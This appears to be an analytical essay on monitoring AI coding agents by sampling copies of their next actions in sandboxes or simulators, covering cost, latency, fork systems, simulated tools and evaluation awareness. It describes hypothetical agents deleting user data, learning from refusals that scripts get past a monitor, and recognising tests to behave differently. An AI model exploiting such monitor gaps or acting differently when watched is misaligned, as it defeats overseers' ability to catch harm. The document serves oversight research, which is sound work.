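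The worked example also has an unusually long output for a coding agent. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median step read about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote only 214. Such a step would cost about $0.06 on GPT-6.2 Astra, three quarters of it for reading cached context. Ten copies would add about $0.63 if the input were billed separately for each, but $0.14 if it were billed only once.

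The researchers estimated that cached context accounted for 59.5% of total spending, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. They used older prices, with cached tokens at a tenth of the input price. An average session cost $9.70, so running ten separate copies at every step would add about $97 per session if each copy cost as much as the live step. The developers recorded their own research work, and other users' sessions may differ.

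Long reasoning reverses this pattern, because writing costs more than reading cached context when G is greater than rN/w. With 100,000 cached tokens, the threshold is 2,000 written tokens at the prices in the worked example, 1,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra and 500 on Claude Fable 5.2. If an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, the writing costs $0.80 and reading the context costs $0.04. Ten copies add about $8.40, and charging for the context once instead of ten times would reduce that by only $0.36.

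A committed preview takes slightly less computation than an independent one, because the agent carries out one of the ten samples and doesn't need an eleventh. In the worked example, it adds 180,000 units instead of 200,000.

The judge adds its own cost. Suppose it has the same prices as the agent, reads the same 100,000 tokens from a cache and writes a 100-token verdict on each short command. Judging ten commands in separate calls costs about 105,000 units, while judging all ten in one call costs about 15,000. A judge with different weights or different opening instructions can't use the agent's cache, so it has to read the context at full price the first time.

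### How long the agent has to wait

The monitor can run the copies at the same time, but it has to wait for the slowest. Zhu and colleagues' figures for Codex allow a rough estimate of one copy's time. The median delay before writing began was about 3.1 seconds, and the median writing speed was 61.3 tokens per second, so a copy that writes G tokens takes about

3.1 + G/61.3 seconds

This gives a delay of 7 seconds for 214 tokens, 36 seconds for 2,000 and five and a half minutes for 20,000. Long reasoning therefore dominates the delay even more clearly than it dominates the computation. A same-seed preview also needs deterministic serving, which can slow each copy further.

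Waiting for the slowest copy takes longer than waiting for a typical one. Across all steps in Zhu and colleagues' data, the model's part of a step took a median of 4.9 seconds, with a 90th percentile of 20.2 seconds and a 99th percentile of 1.3 minutes. If the times for ten copies were drawn independently from this distribution, the slowest would take more than 20.2 seconds in 65% of previews. With 100 copies, the slowest would take more than 1.3 minutes in 63% of previews.

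Real copies are probably more alike than that, because the distribution mixes easy steps with hard ones, but they can still differ a lot. Gretz and colleagues had agents repeat tasks from two benchmarks and compared the token counts with those of the original runs. The median repeat used about as many tokens as the original, but at the 95th percentile the count was 3.84 times the original on one benchmark and 4.52 times on the other. These figures cover whole sessions, in which an early difference can affect many later steps, so they don't show the spread for a single step.

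A 20-second wait may be acceptable once but not at every step. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' data involved 8.8 model calls and took 4.3 minutes. Another 20 seconds per call would add nearly three minutes.

The live agent can save time by writing its action while the copies write theirs, as long as the harness holds the command until the judge has finished. The preview is still independent. With ten copies, the delay is the length of the slowest of eleven parallel calls, instead of the slowest of ten plus one more call.

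The monitor could also set a deadline and ignore copies that miss it, but the remaining sample might be biased. If the disk-cleaning agent lists files after a few words of reasoning but deletes user data only after reasoning at length, the copies that finish first will make deletion look too rare. The monitor should record a late copy's action as unknown, and might hold a consequential step until that copy finishes.

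Anthropic's fast mode avoids this problem by writing up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for twice the price. But switching between normal and fast modes invalidates the cached conversation, so copies in fast mode can't share the cache of a live agent running at normal speed. Anthropic also halves the price for requests that can wait in a batch. The wait rules this out for an agent about to act, but it would suit a developer who wants to replay saved contexts later and estimate harm rates from them.

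### Ways to spend less

The table uses the worked example's prices and token counts. Its figures for copies that start after the reasoning are based on the assumption that the agent writes 1,900 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token command.

| Method | Average cost added per step | What the monitor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate copies at every step | 200,000 | Nothing |
| Ten copies at 5% of steps | 10,000 | Evidence about the other 95% |
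| One copy at a time, up to ten, until one is harmful | 20,000 to 200,000 | Speed, and a precise harm rate |
| Ten copies that start after the reasoning | About 109,000 | Other reasoning the agent might have written |
| Ten samples from a model at a quarter of the price | 50,000 | Samples from the agent's own policy |

Previewing only consequential steps saves the most. Sampling ten copies at 5% of steps adds 0.05 × 10, or half of the agent's base cost, if those steps cost the same as the others, which they may not. Zhu and colleagues put the median cost of a step at $0.07 and the 99th percentile at $0.72. If the selected steps cost three times the average, previewing them would add one and a half times the base cost.

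It is hard to choose which steps to preview. Tool names don't help much, because the shell, file-reading and file-editing tools account for more than 80% of Claude Code's calls, and a shell call can be harmless or destructive. The monitor would also miss risks if it waited for the live agent's command and started copies only when that command would change something. The disk-cleaning agent proposes a file listing 60% of the time, and in those cases the monitor would never discover that the agent might have deleted user data.

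To get an early warning, the monitor has to use the context to choose which steps to preview, before the agent proposes anything. It might preview a step after two gentle methods have failed, or when the agent first gains access to personal folders. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar approach in an earlier robotics system called DreamAvoid, which samples several possible movements and simulates their short-term consequences, but intervenes only in a critical phase of the task.

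Any selection rule also limits what the preview can detect. If the rule picks out 80% of the steps with a 10% harm rate, and ten copies reveal the danger in 65% of those, the monitor detects 52% of all such steps. A few previews at randomly chosen steps would help reveal what the rule misses.

Stopping at the first harmful sample saves money mainly on dangerous steps, and running the copies one after another takes much longer than running them in parallel. Ten sequential copies at the average of 11.5 seconds per step would take nearly two minutes.

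If the copies start after the live agent's reasoning, each copy in the example writes 100 tokens instead of 2,000. The copies still read the context and the reasoning, so the total falls only from 200,000 to about 109,000 units. If the provider charged for the shared input once, the total would fall from 110,000 to about 17,000. The copies finish within a few seconds, but they can't start until the live agent finishes reasoning. An outside monitor may not be able to use this method, because Claude Code and Codex save the reasoning only in encrypted form.

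### Why a smaller model is not a copy

A small model can be very cheap. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.01 per million cached tokens and $0.50 per million written tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. In the worked example, ten samples from it would cost about $0.02, compared with $1.00 for ten copies of an agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.2. Haiku can't use Fable's cache because its weights are different, so reading the prompt for the first time adds about a cent.

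Developers already use small models to predict an agent's next action, but they do so to make the agent faster. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) calls such a model a speculator. The speculator predicts the action while the agent is still choosing it, and the system starts carrying out the predicted action. If the agent then chooses the same action, the result is ready sooner. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reports correct predictions of the next action up to 55% of the time and time savings of up to 20%. In *AOSpec* (2026), a predictor that could offer 32 candidates included the agent's next action 23.7% of the time.

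These rates are hard to interpret for a preview. Even a perfect copy of the disk-cleaning agent would match the live action only 46% of the time. A small model could also reach a high rate by predicting common, harmless actions and never the deletion. When speculation is used to save time, a wrong guess wastes some computation but the agent's own action still goes ahead, whereas in monitoring a wrong guess can mean that a needed warning never comes. *Speculate with Memory* also excludes actions with irreversible effects from early execution, so its time savings come from steps that matter little for monitoring.

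A model with different weights has a different policy from the agent's, and taking more samples doesn't correct the difference. Suppose the agent would delete user data with probability 10% and a smaller model would do so with probability 1%. Ten samples from the smaller model would include a deletion 9.6% of the time, compared with 65% for ten samples from copies of the agent. A thousand samples from the smaller model would give a fairly precise estimate of its own 1% rate, not the agent's 10%.

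Running the agent's own model with less reasoning causes a similar problem. OpenAI notes that lower reasoning effort can reduce both token use and delay. The weights stay the same, but shorter reasoning can lead to different actions, so the samples no longer follow the live agent's policy.

Importance sampling could in principle correct for the small model's different probabilities. The agent's model would read each sampled text and compute how likely it would have been to write it, which takes less time than writing the text. But the monitor would need access to those probabilities, and the small model might rarely produce the harmful action. It is simpler to use the small model to help choose which steps to preview. If one of its samples deletes user data, the monitor can run full copies of the agent. The monitor should not skip the full copies just because ten samples from the small model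 were harmless.

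## Can a preview look further than one step?

Actions that each look acceptable can cause harm in combination. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent moves the user's photos into a temporary folder to look for duplicates, and three steps later restarts the computer to finish an update. The computer empties that folder when it restarts, which deletes the photos. A judge who reads only one of these two commands sees either a reversible move or routine maintenance.

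The easiest remedy is to show the judge the agent's past actions along with the proposed one, because the restart looks dangerous to anyone who knows where the photos are. Looking ahead is more useful when harm becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box stuck in a corner makes the level impossible to finish even though play continues. An agent that deletes an old backup makes a similar mistake if it later damages the original files.

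Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the chance of an event over several steps as a probability. If g is 1 when the agent takes a harmful action A in state S, and 0 otherwise, the risk over the next L steps is

P(g(S_{t+j}, A_{t+j}) = 1 for at least one j from 1 to L | S_t, A_t)

A monitor can estimate this risk by letting each copy continue for L steps and counting the runs in which harm occurs. Each run counts as one sample, so ten harmless five-step runs are still compatible with a 26% chance of harm over those five steps. These runs estimate risk but don't predict the agent's exact path. If the disk-cleaning agent's three probabilities stayed the same at each step, a copy would match all of its next five actions only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵).

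To choose its second action, a copy has to read the result of its first. In a preview nobody executes the first action, so there is no result to read. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) writes the missing piece in two stages. The action a_t turns the environment's state s_t into a new state s_{t+1}, which then produces the observation o_{t+1}:

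P(o_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = ∫ Ω(o_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) T(ds_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

T gives the probability of each new state, and Ω gives the probability of each observation in that state. The monitor has the agent's policy, because it can run the model, but it doesn't have T or Ω. It can instead copy the real environment, have a language model make up the environment's responses, or train a model to predict them.

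### Running the copies on a copied computer

Duplicating every file on a laptop ten times would be slow, so systems for this purpose use copy-on-write. All the copies of the agent read the same original files, and the system duplicates a file only when a copy first changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, a file system that works this way. It gives each copy a branch, a private view of the files with its own layer for changes. When a program opens a file, BranchFS looks in that layer first and then in the original folder. When a program deletes a file, BranchFS hides the original by adding a marker to the layer.

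Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Applying a branch's changes to the original folder took from 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte to 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte, and discarding them took less than a millisecond. Reading was slower than on the ordinary file system, at 1,655 megabytes per second compared with 8,800, although a faster mode for unchanged files reached 7,236.

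Even with a one-step preview, a branch lets the judge inspect what a command did instead of working it out from the text. A judge who overlooks an unescaped tilde in a delete command will probably notice an empty home directory. The monitor could also extend a committed preview to several steps by applying the changes from an approved branch and giving the live agent the context of the copy that ran there.

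But a branch can behave differently from the real computer. BranchFS hides a deleted file and leaves the original in place, so deleting files in a branch frees no real disk space. Unless the file system corrects the free space it reports, a copy of the disk-cleaning agent could delete 50 gigabytes, find the disk as full as before, and look for something else to delete. The preview would then overstate the agent's harm rate.

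BranchFS also covers only files. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would manage running programs as well, but they haven't built it. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already saves both. Planarian briefly freezes the agent's sandbox between tool calls and records its files and the memory of its running programs in a snapshot. The system can later return the sandbox to that snapshot (a rollback) or start a second sandbox from it (a fork).

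After the first snapshot, Planarian usually saves only what has changed, and it does much of this work while the agent waits for the model's next output. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian's snapshots after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 software configuration tasks, they added under 3%, compared with 59% for full snapshots. The researchers replayed recorded tool calls, so differences in the agent's choices did not affect the comparisons.

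Programs that hold a lot of data in memory are harder to fork. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Innovus, a commercial chip-design program. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. Their system forked the running session in 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. It uses copy-on-write, so the copies share memory and the system duplicates a 4-kilobyte block only when one of them changes it.

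Sharing saves less memory as the copies do different things. For six sessions with the larger design, it reduced memory use by 72% right after the fork, but by only 34% after each session had made its own edits. The six sessions then used 40.9 gigabytes, compared with 62.4 without sharing.

These times exclude the language model, which would take most of the time in a preview. Steps in Zhu and colleagues' data averaged 11.5 seconds, so five steps would take about a minute even if forking the computer were instant.

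### What a copied computer leaves out

An agent's environment often extends beyond its own machine, to company databases, web services and other people. Planarian reverses some external changes with compensating actions, which are requests that undo earlier ones. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the old values, and it restores them on a rollback. In a test with 50 database tasks, these steps and the local snapshots together added 3% to the total time. Planarian blocks any request that it can't reverse, and the prototype supports only database commands.

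Compensating actions don't help much when copies run at the same time, because the copies would all be changing the same database. Planarian therefore blocks a forked sandbox from using a remote service unless the service can create separate branches of its data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. Without that support, a copy gets an error where the live agent would get an answer, and the rest of the preview shows what an agent would do without access to its database.

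The monitor could run the copies one after another and undo each one's changes, but other people might read or edit the data in the meantime. Planarian's guarantee of consistency assumes that nobody else affects the data the agent uses.

A rollback can't undo a message that somebody has already read. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back external actions until the system accepts a branch, and dropping them if it discards the branch. This would stop a copy from sending an email, but it would not supply a reply. If the copy asks a colleague whether a folder is still needed, it can't continue realistically without a simulated reply from the colleague.

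The user is also part of the environment. An average request takes 8.8 model calls, so a preview much longer than that usually has to simulate the user as well as copy the computer.

### Inventing the tool's response

When a monitor can't copy the environment, it can use a tool simulator, often another language model, to invent the environment's responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used one to extend its forecasts from chat to coding agents. OpenAI's researchers couldn't reconstruct every outside system the agents had used, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to forecast.

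They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, choosing at random from those with a complete record of the code. GPT-5.5 then produced a new final turn for each session, while GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools with four aids:

- The original session, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result as before.
- The code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands that didn't need a network.
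- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

The original session also helped reproduce failures such as a lost connection. The researchers consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

In a test of realism, a judge built on GPT-5.4 received the shared start of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

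That result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that an agent behaves the same way in both environments. An average near 50% can hide rare failures. If 99% of simulated endings were impossible to tell from real ones and the other 1% were obvious fakes, the judge would pick the simulated ending as the real one 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%, of the time. Harmful actions are also rare, and they could be concentrated in that 1%.

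The judge may also be easy to fool. The researchers improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so the final simulator was good at getting past this judge. Both used GPT-5.4 and might overlook the same flaws. Another model, or a person who knew the code, might be harder to fool.

A more basic problem is that a response can look real and still be wrong. A listing that puts "old_backup" at 2 gigabytes is as believable as one that puts it at 200, but the disk-cleaning agent would probably keep the 2-gigabyte folder and consider deleting the 200-gigabyte one. *EnvSimBench* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models that simulate environments, which is that the model must accurately predict the change of state and the response, given the current state and the tool's code. It also notes that researchers who train agents in simulated environments have rarely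 examined whether the simulations are accurate enough.

OpenAI's researchers found that when GPT-5.4 used simulated tools to continue its own earlier sessions, several kinds of misaligned behaviour occurred at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This is more direct evidence for the simulator than the realism test, but like the chat forecasts, it covers only average rates.

A live preview would also have less information than the simulator in this experiment, which had the tool results from the real final turn. A preview runs before the live agent acts, so those results don't exist yet. A preview's simulator could still use earlier results from the same session and a fork of the current files. It would be least reliable on new queries to outside systems, which are typical of exploratory actions.

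In preliminary experiments with chat, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts over simulating one. This is a reason to look for evidence that long previews help before running them. The finding may not apply to coding agents, whose later steps depend more on what they have already changed.

### Learned models of the environment

Reinforcement-learning researchers studied longer predictions before language-model agents became common. Chung and colleagues trained four agents to play Sokoban and tried to predict each agent's next five moves, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They compared predictions based on the agent's internal state, such as its plan, with predictions based on a simulation. For the simulation, they ran the agent for five steps inside a world model, a neural network trained to predict how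 the game responds to each move.

Two of the agents chose moves by explicitly planning ahead. For one of them, MuZero, access to its plan raised the predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87%. The other two agents made no explicit plan, and access to their internal states improved predictions only moderately. Simulating these two in a world model gave more accurate predictions than the planning agents' plans did, because the world model was nearly perfect and the agents behaved in it almost exactly as they did in the real game.

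The researchers then made the world model worse by shrinking the network, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the agent's position slightly wrongly. Predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. A plan can get some details of the future wrong and still show what the agent intends to do. In a simulation, those wrong details become the agent's input, and it may respond to positions it never met in training. For example, the smaller network let the agent push a box through a wall.

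This comparison used plans for one pair of agents and simulation for the other, so some of the difference may come from the agents themselves. The agents also always took their most likely move, so one simulated run was enough, whereas a language-model agent needs many. A language model's written plan also isn't equivalent to MuZero's, because MuZero's search directly determines its move.

World models for language-model agents now work in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to simulate an environment, such as a computer terminal. The model receives a description of the initial files and settings, then predicts what the terminal would print after each command.

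*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* points out that a realistic state can be too large for one prompt, so a fixed summary may omit the facts that determine the environment's response. The disk-cleaning agent lists the largest files because its context doesn't show what is using the space. A simulator that reads only that context has to guess the list.

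*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of this work, describes a recurring failure called hallucination drift, in which simulated responses become less like those of any real environment as an agent explores states not covered in the simulator's training. The review also cites an experiment in which agents trained on simulated office tasks did better than agents trained on real ones, possibly because the simulation responded more consistently. A simulator can therefore be useful for training even if it isn't accurate enough for forecasting.

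Other people add more uncertainty. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of games with several players. When the simulator didn't know the other players' moves, plans did better in simulation than in the real game. Choosing among more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain. A monitor that ran many simulated futures and chose the safest would risk the same error, because it would tend to favour futures in which the simulator had missed a danger.

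In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem by predicting several possible replies and their probabilities. To collect training data, they saved the state of a conversation, took the same action from it 50 times and grouped the responses. An agent using the resulting model had the best average result on 13 of 15 measures across five negotiation and conversation environments. Language models played the other people in these environments, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method predicts human replies.

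### How errors compound

Suppose a simulated response is wrong enough to change the copy's next action in 5% of steps, and a copy that leaves the realistic path never returns. After L steps, the share of copies still on a realistic path is 0.95^L. The table shows this share for three error rates.

| Steps | 1% error per step | 5% error per step | 10% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
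| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

At an error rate of 5% per step, only 60% of the runs are still realistic after ten steps. If 20% of the realistic runs end in harm but only 2% of the unrealistic ones do, the preview gives a risk of 12.8% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%), when the true figure is 20%. Running more copies would not correct this underestimate.

The calculation treats the errors as independent. Drift would make later errors more likely, because one wrong response takes the copy into less familiar states. But some errors have no lasting effect, for example when a copy picks a different search command and finds the same file. A developer could measure the real error rate by replaying finished sessions and checking how often a simulated response changes the agent's next action.

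Copies that run in a faithful fork of the computer don't accumulate this kind of error until they need something outside the fork. In other cases, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* recommends using new observations to correct the errors. A monitor can do this by previewing only a few steps and restarting from the live context after each real tool result. With ten copies and five steps, this takes 50 extra model calls for every live step.

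### When a copy acts on the real world

A one-step preview executes nothing, so its copies can't do damage. A longer preview executes the copies' commands somewhere, and a mistake in the set-up can send those commands to the wrong place. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports such a mistake in its own system, which records agents' runs so that auditors can replay them.

One of NovaFabric's replay modes feeds recorded model responses back to the agent's program, so the program can run without a live model. In a test with ten recorded runs, none of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight stalled on network steps because the software had replaced the model's responses but left the tools connected to the outside world. The software included a component for replacing tool responses, which had passed its own tests, but the replay engine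 never used it.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili confirmed the cause with a recording of one model call and one remote command, both with stored responses. The replayed program received the stored model response, then tried to connect to the real host named in the recording and timed out. The replay's record would not have revealed the problem, because it counted the tool calls as replaced when none were. He has since corrected the count.

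In a preview, the same fault could make the monitor more dangerous than the agent. If commands from ten copies reached the user's real disk, at least one copy would delete user data 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the live agent alone. The copies would also run actions that the live agent might never have chosen.

The safest design blocks everything by default. If the copies' sandbox has no network connection and no working passwords, a tool that the developer forgot to replace will fail instead of acting. The developer can check this by having a copy try to contact a test server and confirming that nothing arrives.

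Even then, small gaps can remain. In Wang and Zheng's file system, a link to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so a copy that follows the link might change the user's data. Read-only access can have effects too, since opening a message may mark it as read.

### A forecast that the monitor makes false

A copy that runs for several steps without a monitor shows what the agent would do if nobody intervened. The live agent has a monitor, so its run will go differently. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent's harm rate stays at 10% for five steps. Without a monitor, it deletes user data in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of runs. If the judge that misses 20% of harmful actions checks every command and blocks those it flags, the agent deletes user data at 2% of steps and in 9.6% of runs.

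The second figure is uncertain because a refusal becomes part of the agent's context. The agent might give up on deletion or look for another way to do it. Copies that never receive a refusal provide no evidence about which is more likely.

Pham and colleagues' model has a similar mismatch. It predicts how a conversation will end if the agent continues without the model's advice, but the system advises the agent again at every later turn. The agent still did well in their tests, so such predictions can still be useful for comparing actions. The mismatch matters more when a monitor treats the predicted value as the actual probability of harm.

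The obvious correction is to run the copies under the same monitor as the live agent, which lets them react to refusals. This takes little extra compute if the monitor only checks each proposed command. It takes far more if the monitor also previews every step, because each copy then needs copies of its own. With ten copies and a horizon of three steps, an ordinary preview takes 30 model calls. The total rises to 1,330 if every copy, including those inside other previews, also gets a ten-copy preview of its remaining steps before each action after its first.

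Interventions also make the forecasts harder to check. If the monitor stops a task because four copies in ten caused harm, nobody finds out whether the live agent would have done so. The tasks that continue are the ones that looked safest, so a developer can use them to find missed dangers but not false alarms. To measure false alarms, the developer could let some stopped tasks continue in an isolated copy of the environment, where mistakes do no lasting damage.

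## Can a copy tell that it is being previewed, and does it then act differently?

Suppose a monitor copies the disk-cleaning agent's context exactly and lets the copy produce its next action in the usual way. The copy then has no means of telling that it is a copy:

1. A model's output depends only on its weights, its input, its settings and chance.
2. An exact copy has the same weights, input and settings as the live agent, and its random numbers carry no information about which run it belongs to.
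3. Every possible output therefore has the same probability in both runs, including a line of reasoning such as "this is probably a preview".

In symbols, if C is the context and π the policy, then for every action a

P(a | C, copy) = P(a | C, live) = π(a | C)

The model can still guess that it is a copy. With ten copies and one live agent, that guess would be right ten times out of eleven. But the live agent would make the same guess, so guessing can't make the copies act differently from it.

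The first premise also covers agents that learn in context. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* describes running such an agent either on a record of actions and rewards it collects itself or on a finished record from elsewhere. In both cases, the model computes the agent's action probabilities from that record. A copy given the live agent's history therefore has the same policy as the live agent.

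The second premise is harder to meet because production servers can treat identical contexts differently, as Hydari and Iqbal warn. The mismatch is serious if the copies run a different model version from the live agent. Rounding can also differ slightly, since ten copies that start together may share a batch that doesn't include the live agent. But a model could exploit this only by acting on the last digits of its own calculations, and nobody seems to have reported one that does.

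A copy can detect a preview only through a preview cue, which is anything in its input that differs from what the live agent would see.

### How a cue distorts the harm rate

An agent may also have a general suspicion that it is being previewed, perhaps because its training data described previews. This affects the copies and the live agent equally. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent suspects in half of its reasoning chains that nobody will carry out its next command. It never deletes user data in those chains, but deletes it in 20% of the others. Both the copies and the live agent then delete user data 10% of the time, so the preview is still accurate.

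Suppose a cue raises the copies' share of suspicious chains to 90%. The copies then delete user data 2% of the time, while the live agent still does so 10% of the time. At least one of ten copies deletes data in 18% of previews instead of 65%, and the live agent deletes data after a preview in which no copy did 8.2% of the time instead of 3.5%.

More generally, let s be the share of chains in which the agent is suspicious, h₁ its harm rate in those chains and h₀ its harm rate in the others. If the cue has no other effect, the copies' harm rate differs from the live agent's by

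(s_copy − s_live) × (h₁ − h₀)

The error is zero if the cue doesn't make the copies more suspicious, or if suspicion doesn't change what they do. Otherwise, it can go in either direction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. In the second case, a preview would overstate the danger.

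A cue can also change what the copies do without making them suspicious. If the copies' list of tools omits the file-deletion tool, they will delete fewer files, whether or not they wonder why it is missing.

### What can give a preview away

| Cue | Example on the full laptop | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | A note that nothing will run | Read the action from the copy's ordinary output |
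| Missing tools | No tool for deleting files | Keep the tool list and block execution outside the model |
| Stale times or files | A listing from before the last cleanup | Send the copies the exact text that the live agent receives |
| Implausible tool responses | A folder larger than the whole disk | Preview one step, or run the copies on a fork of the files |
| Altered history | Earlier refusals left out | Copy the whole history unedited |

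Implausible tool responses can't affect a one-step preview, because the copy chooses its action before any response arrives. In longer previews they are hard to eliminate. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied audits in which one model invents a scenario, including the tool responses, for a target model. They showed another instance of the target one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. If the two were indistinguishable, it would rank the audit as more realistic half the time.

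In coding scenarios, the audit won only 9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. Running the target inside Claude Code, with its real instructions and tool definitions, raised this to 21%. Four other targets, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rose only to 2% or 3% inside their own harnesses.

Some of the scenarios were unusual, such as one that gave the model an opportunity to copy itself to another computer, so the researchers also started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the better of their two methods still won less than 20% of the time. OpenAI's tool simulator reached 49.5%, close to parity, but it had the record of the real session and a copy of the code.

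### What refusals reveal to the agent

Refusals that the live agent has already received don't help a copy tell that it is being previewed, because the live agent and an exact copy have both read them. But the agent can learn from them that it has a monitor and what the monitor blocks. If the monitor has refused three shell commands that delete files but allowed a script that does the same, an agent that learns in context has evidence that scripts work better. The next preview will capture any resulting shift toward scripts, since the copies have read the same refusals.

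The pattern of refusals can also reveal that the monitor uses previews. If the monitor stops the disk-cleaning agent whenever one of ten copies proposes a deletion, 90% of the stops interrupt a harmless live action. An agent that proposes a file listing and is told the command was stopped as dangerous can infer that the monitor was reacting to something else. The monitor would reveal less if it refused only harmful live commands.

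Delays are another clue. If the context contains exact times and each preview adds 20 seconds, the agent can work out which steps the monitor considers important. Leaving exact times out of both contexts would prevent this, unless the agent can check a clock.

A refusal might even make the refused action more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied this effect with failed tool calls in agents built on small models. Keeping a failed call in the context made the agents more likely to repeat it. It also made the correct call, which usually differed by a single detail, more likely, but by a smaller amount. The failed call was never the most likely continuation before the failure, but it was afterwards on a large fraction of the test items.

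A refusal that repeats the full delete command could push the agent towards proposing it again, although a monitor's refusal differs from a failed call and a larger model may respond differently. A short statement of the rule might be safer, and a monitor could test both wordings on copies before sending either to the live agent.

What a copy discovers normally disappears with the copy. But in committed previews, the monitor may insert the chosen copy's reasoning into the live agent's context. If that reasoning includes a remark that the tools look fake, the live agent will read that remark at every later step. Copies that can write to the live agent's notes create the same problem.

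### Can models recognize a test when asked?

The closest evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness, which studies whether models can recognize tests rather than previews. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared real conversations between users and GPT-5.2 with conversations in which the researchers had resampled GPT-5.2's last reply, and with a range of traditional tests. In a separate call, GPT-5.2 classified each finished transcript as real use or an evaluation. Other model-based graders checked GPT-5.2's reasoning. One looked for statements that GPT-5.2 was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for reasoning about oversight, such as who might be grading the answer.

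| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Resampled conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.20–26.80% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The resampled conversations scored slightly lower than the real ones on all three measures. With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, these differences are probably too large to be chance, so the resampling didn't reproduce real use exactly. But it didn't make the conversations look more like tests either. Someone using only the classifications in the first column to tell equal numbers of real and resampled conversations apart would be right 50.1% of the time.

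That roughly fits the identical-input argument, since both groups start from real users' messages. The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The researchers also noticed that many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

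These results are encouraging for one-step previews, but GPT-5.2 was asked whether a transcript was an evaluation, and it might do better if asked to spot a resampled reply. The comparison was also limited to ordinary chat and did not include agents with tools.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and averaged the answers into a score. The chance that a random evaluation scored higher than a random transcript of real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best, so previews that contain cues will probably become easier to recognize.

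The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript of real use. This accounted for 11.25% of the variation, and every model rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Li and colleagues tried to remove the effect by having the judging model rewrite the end of each conversation. After it replaced the last nine messages, the model that wrote the original transcript still accounted for a similar share of the variation.

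An exact forked copy can't tell from its history that it is being previewed, because the live agent reads the same history. But when a developer tests a new model by replaying an older model's sessions, the new model may be able to tell, because the history is in a style that it wouldn't encounter in its own sessions.

### Do they raise the matter unprompted?

A model that recognizes a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. One alignment test in the GPT-5.2 study involved checking long documents. The classifier identified all 299 transcripts as evaluations, but the graders found no case in which GPT-5.2 mentioned a test or reasoned about oversight during the task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and recognition on request as closer to an upper bound.

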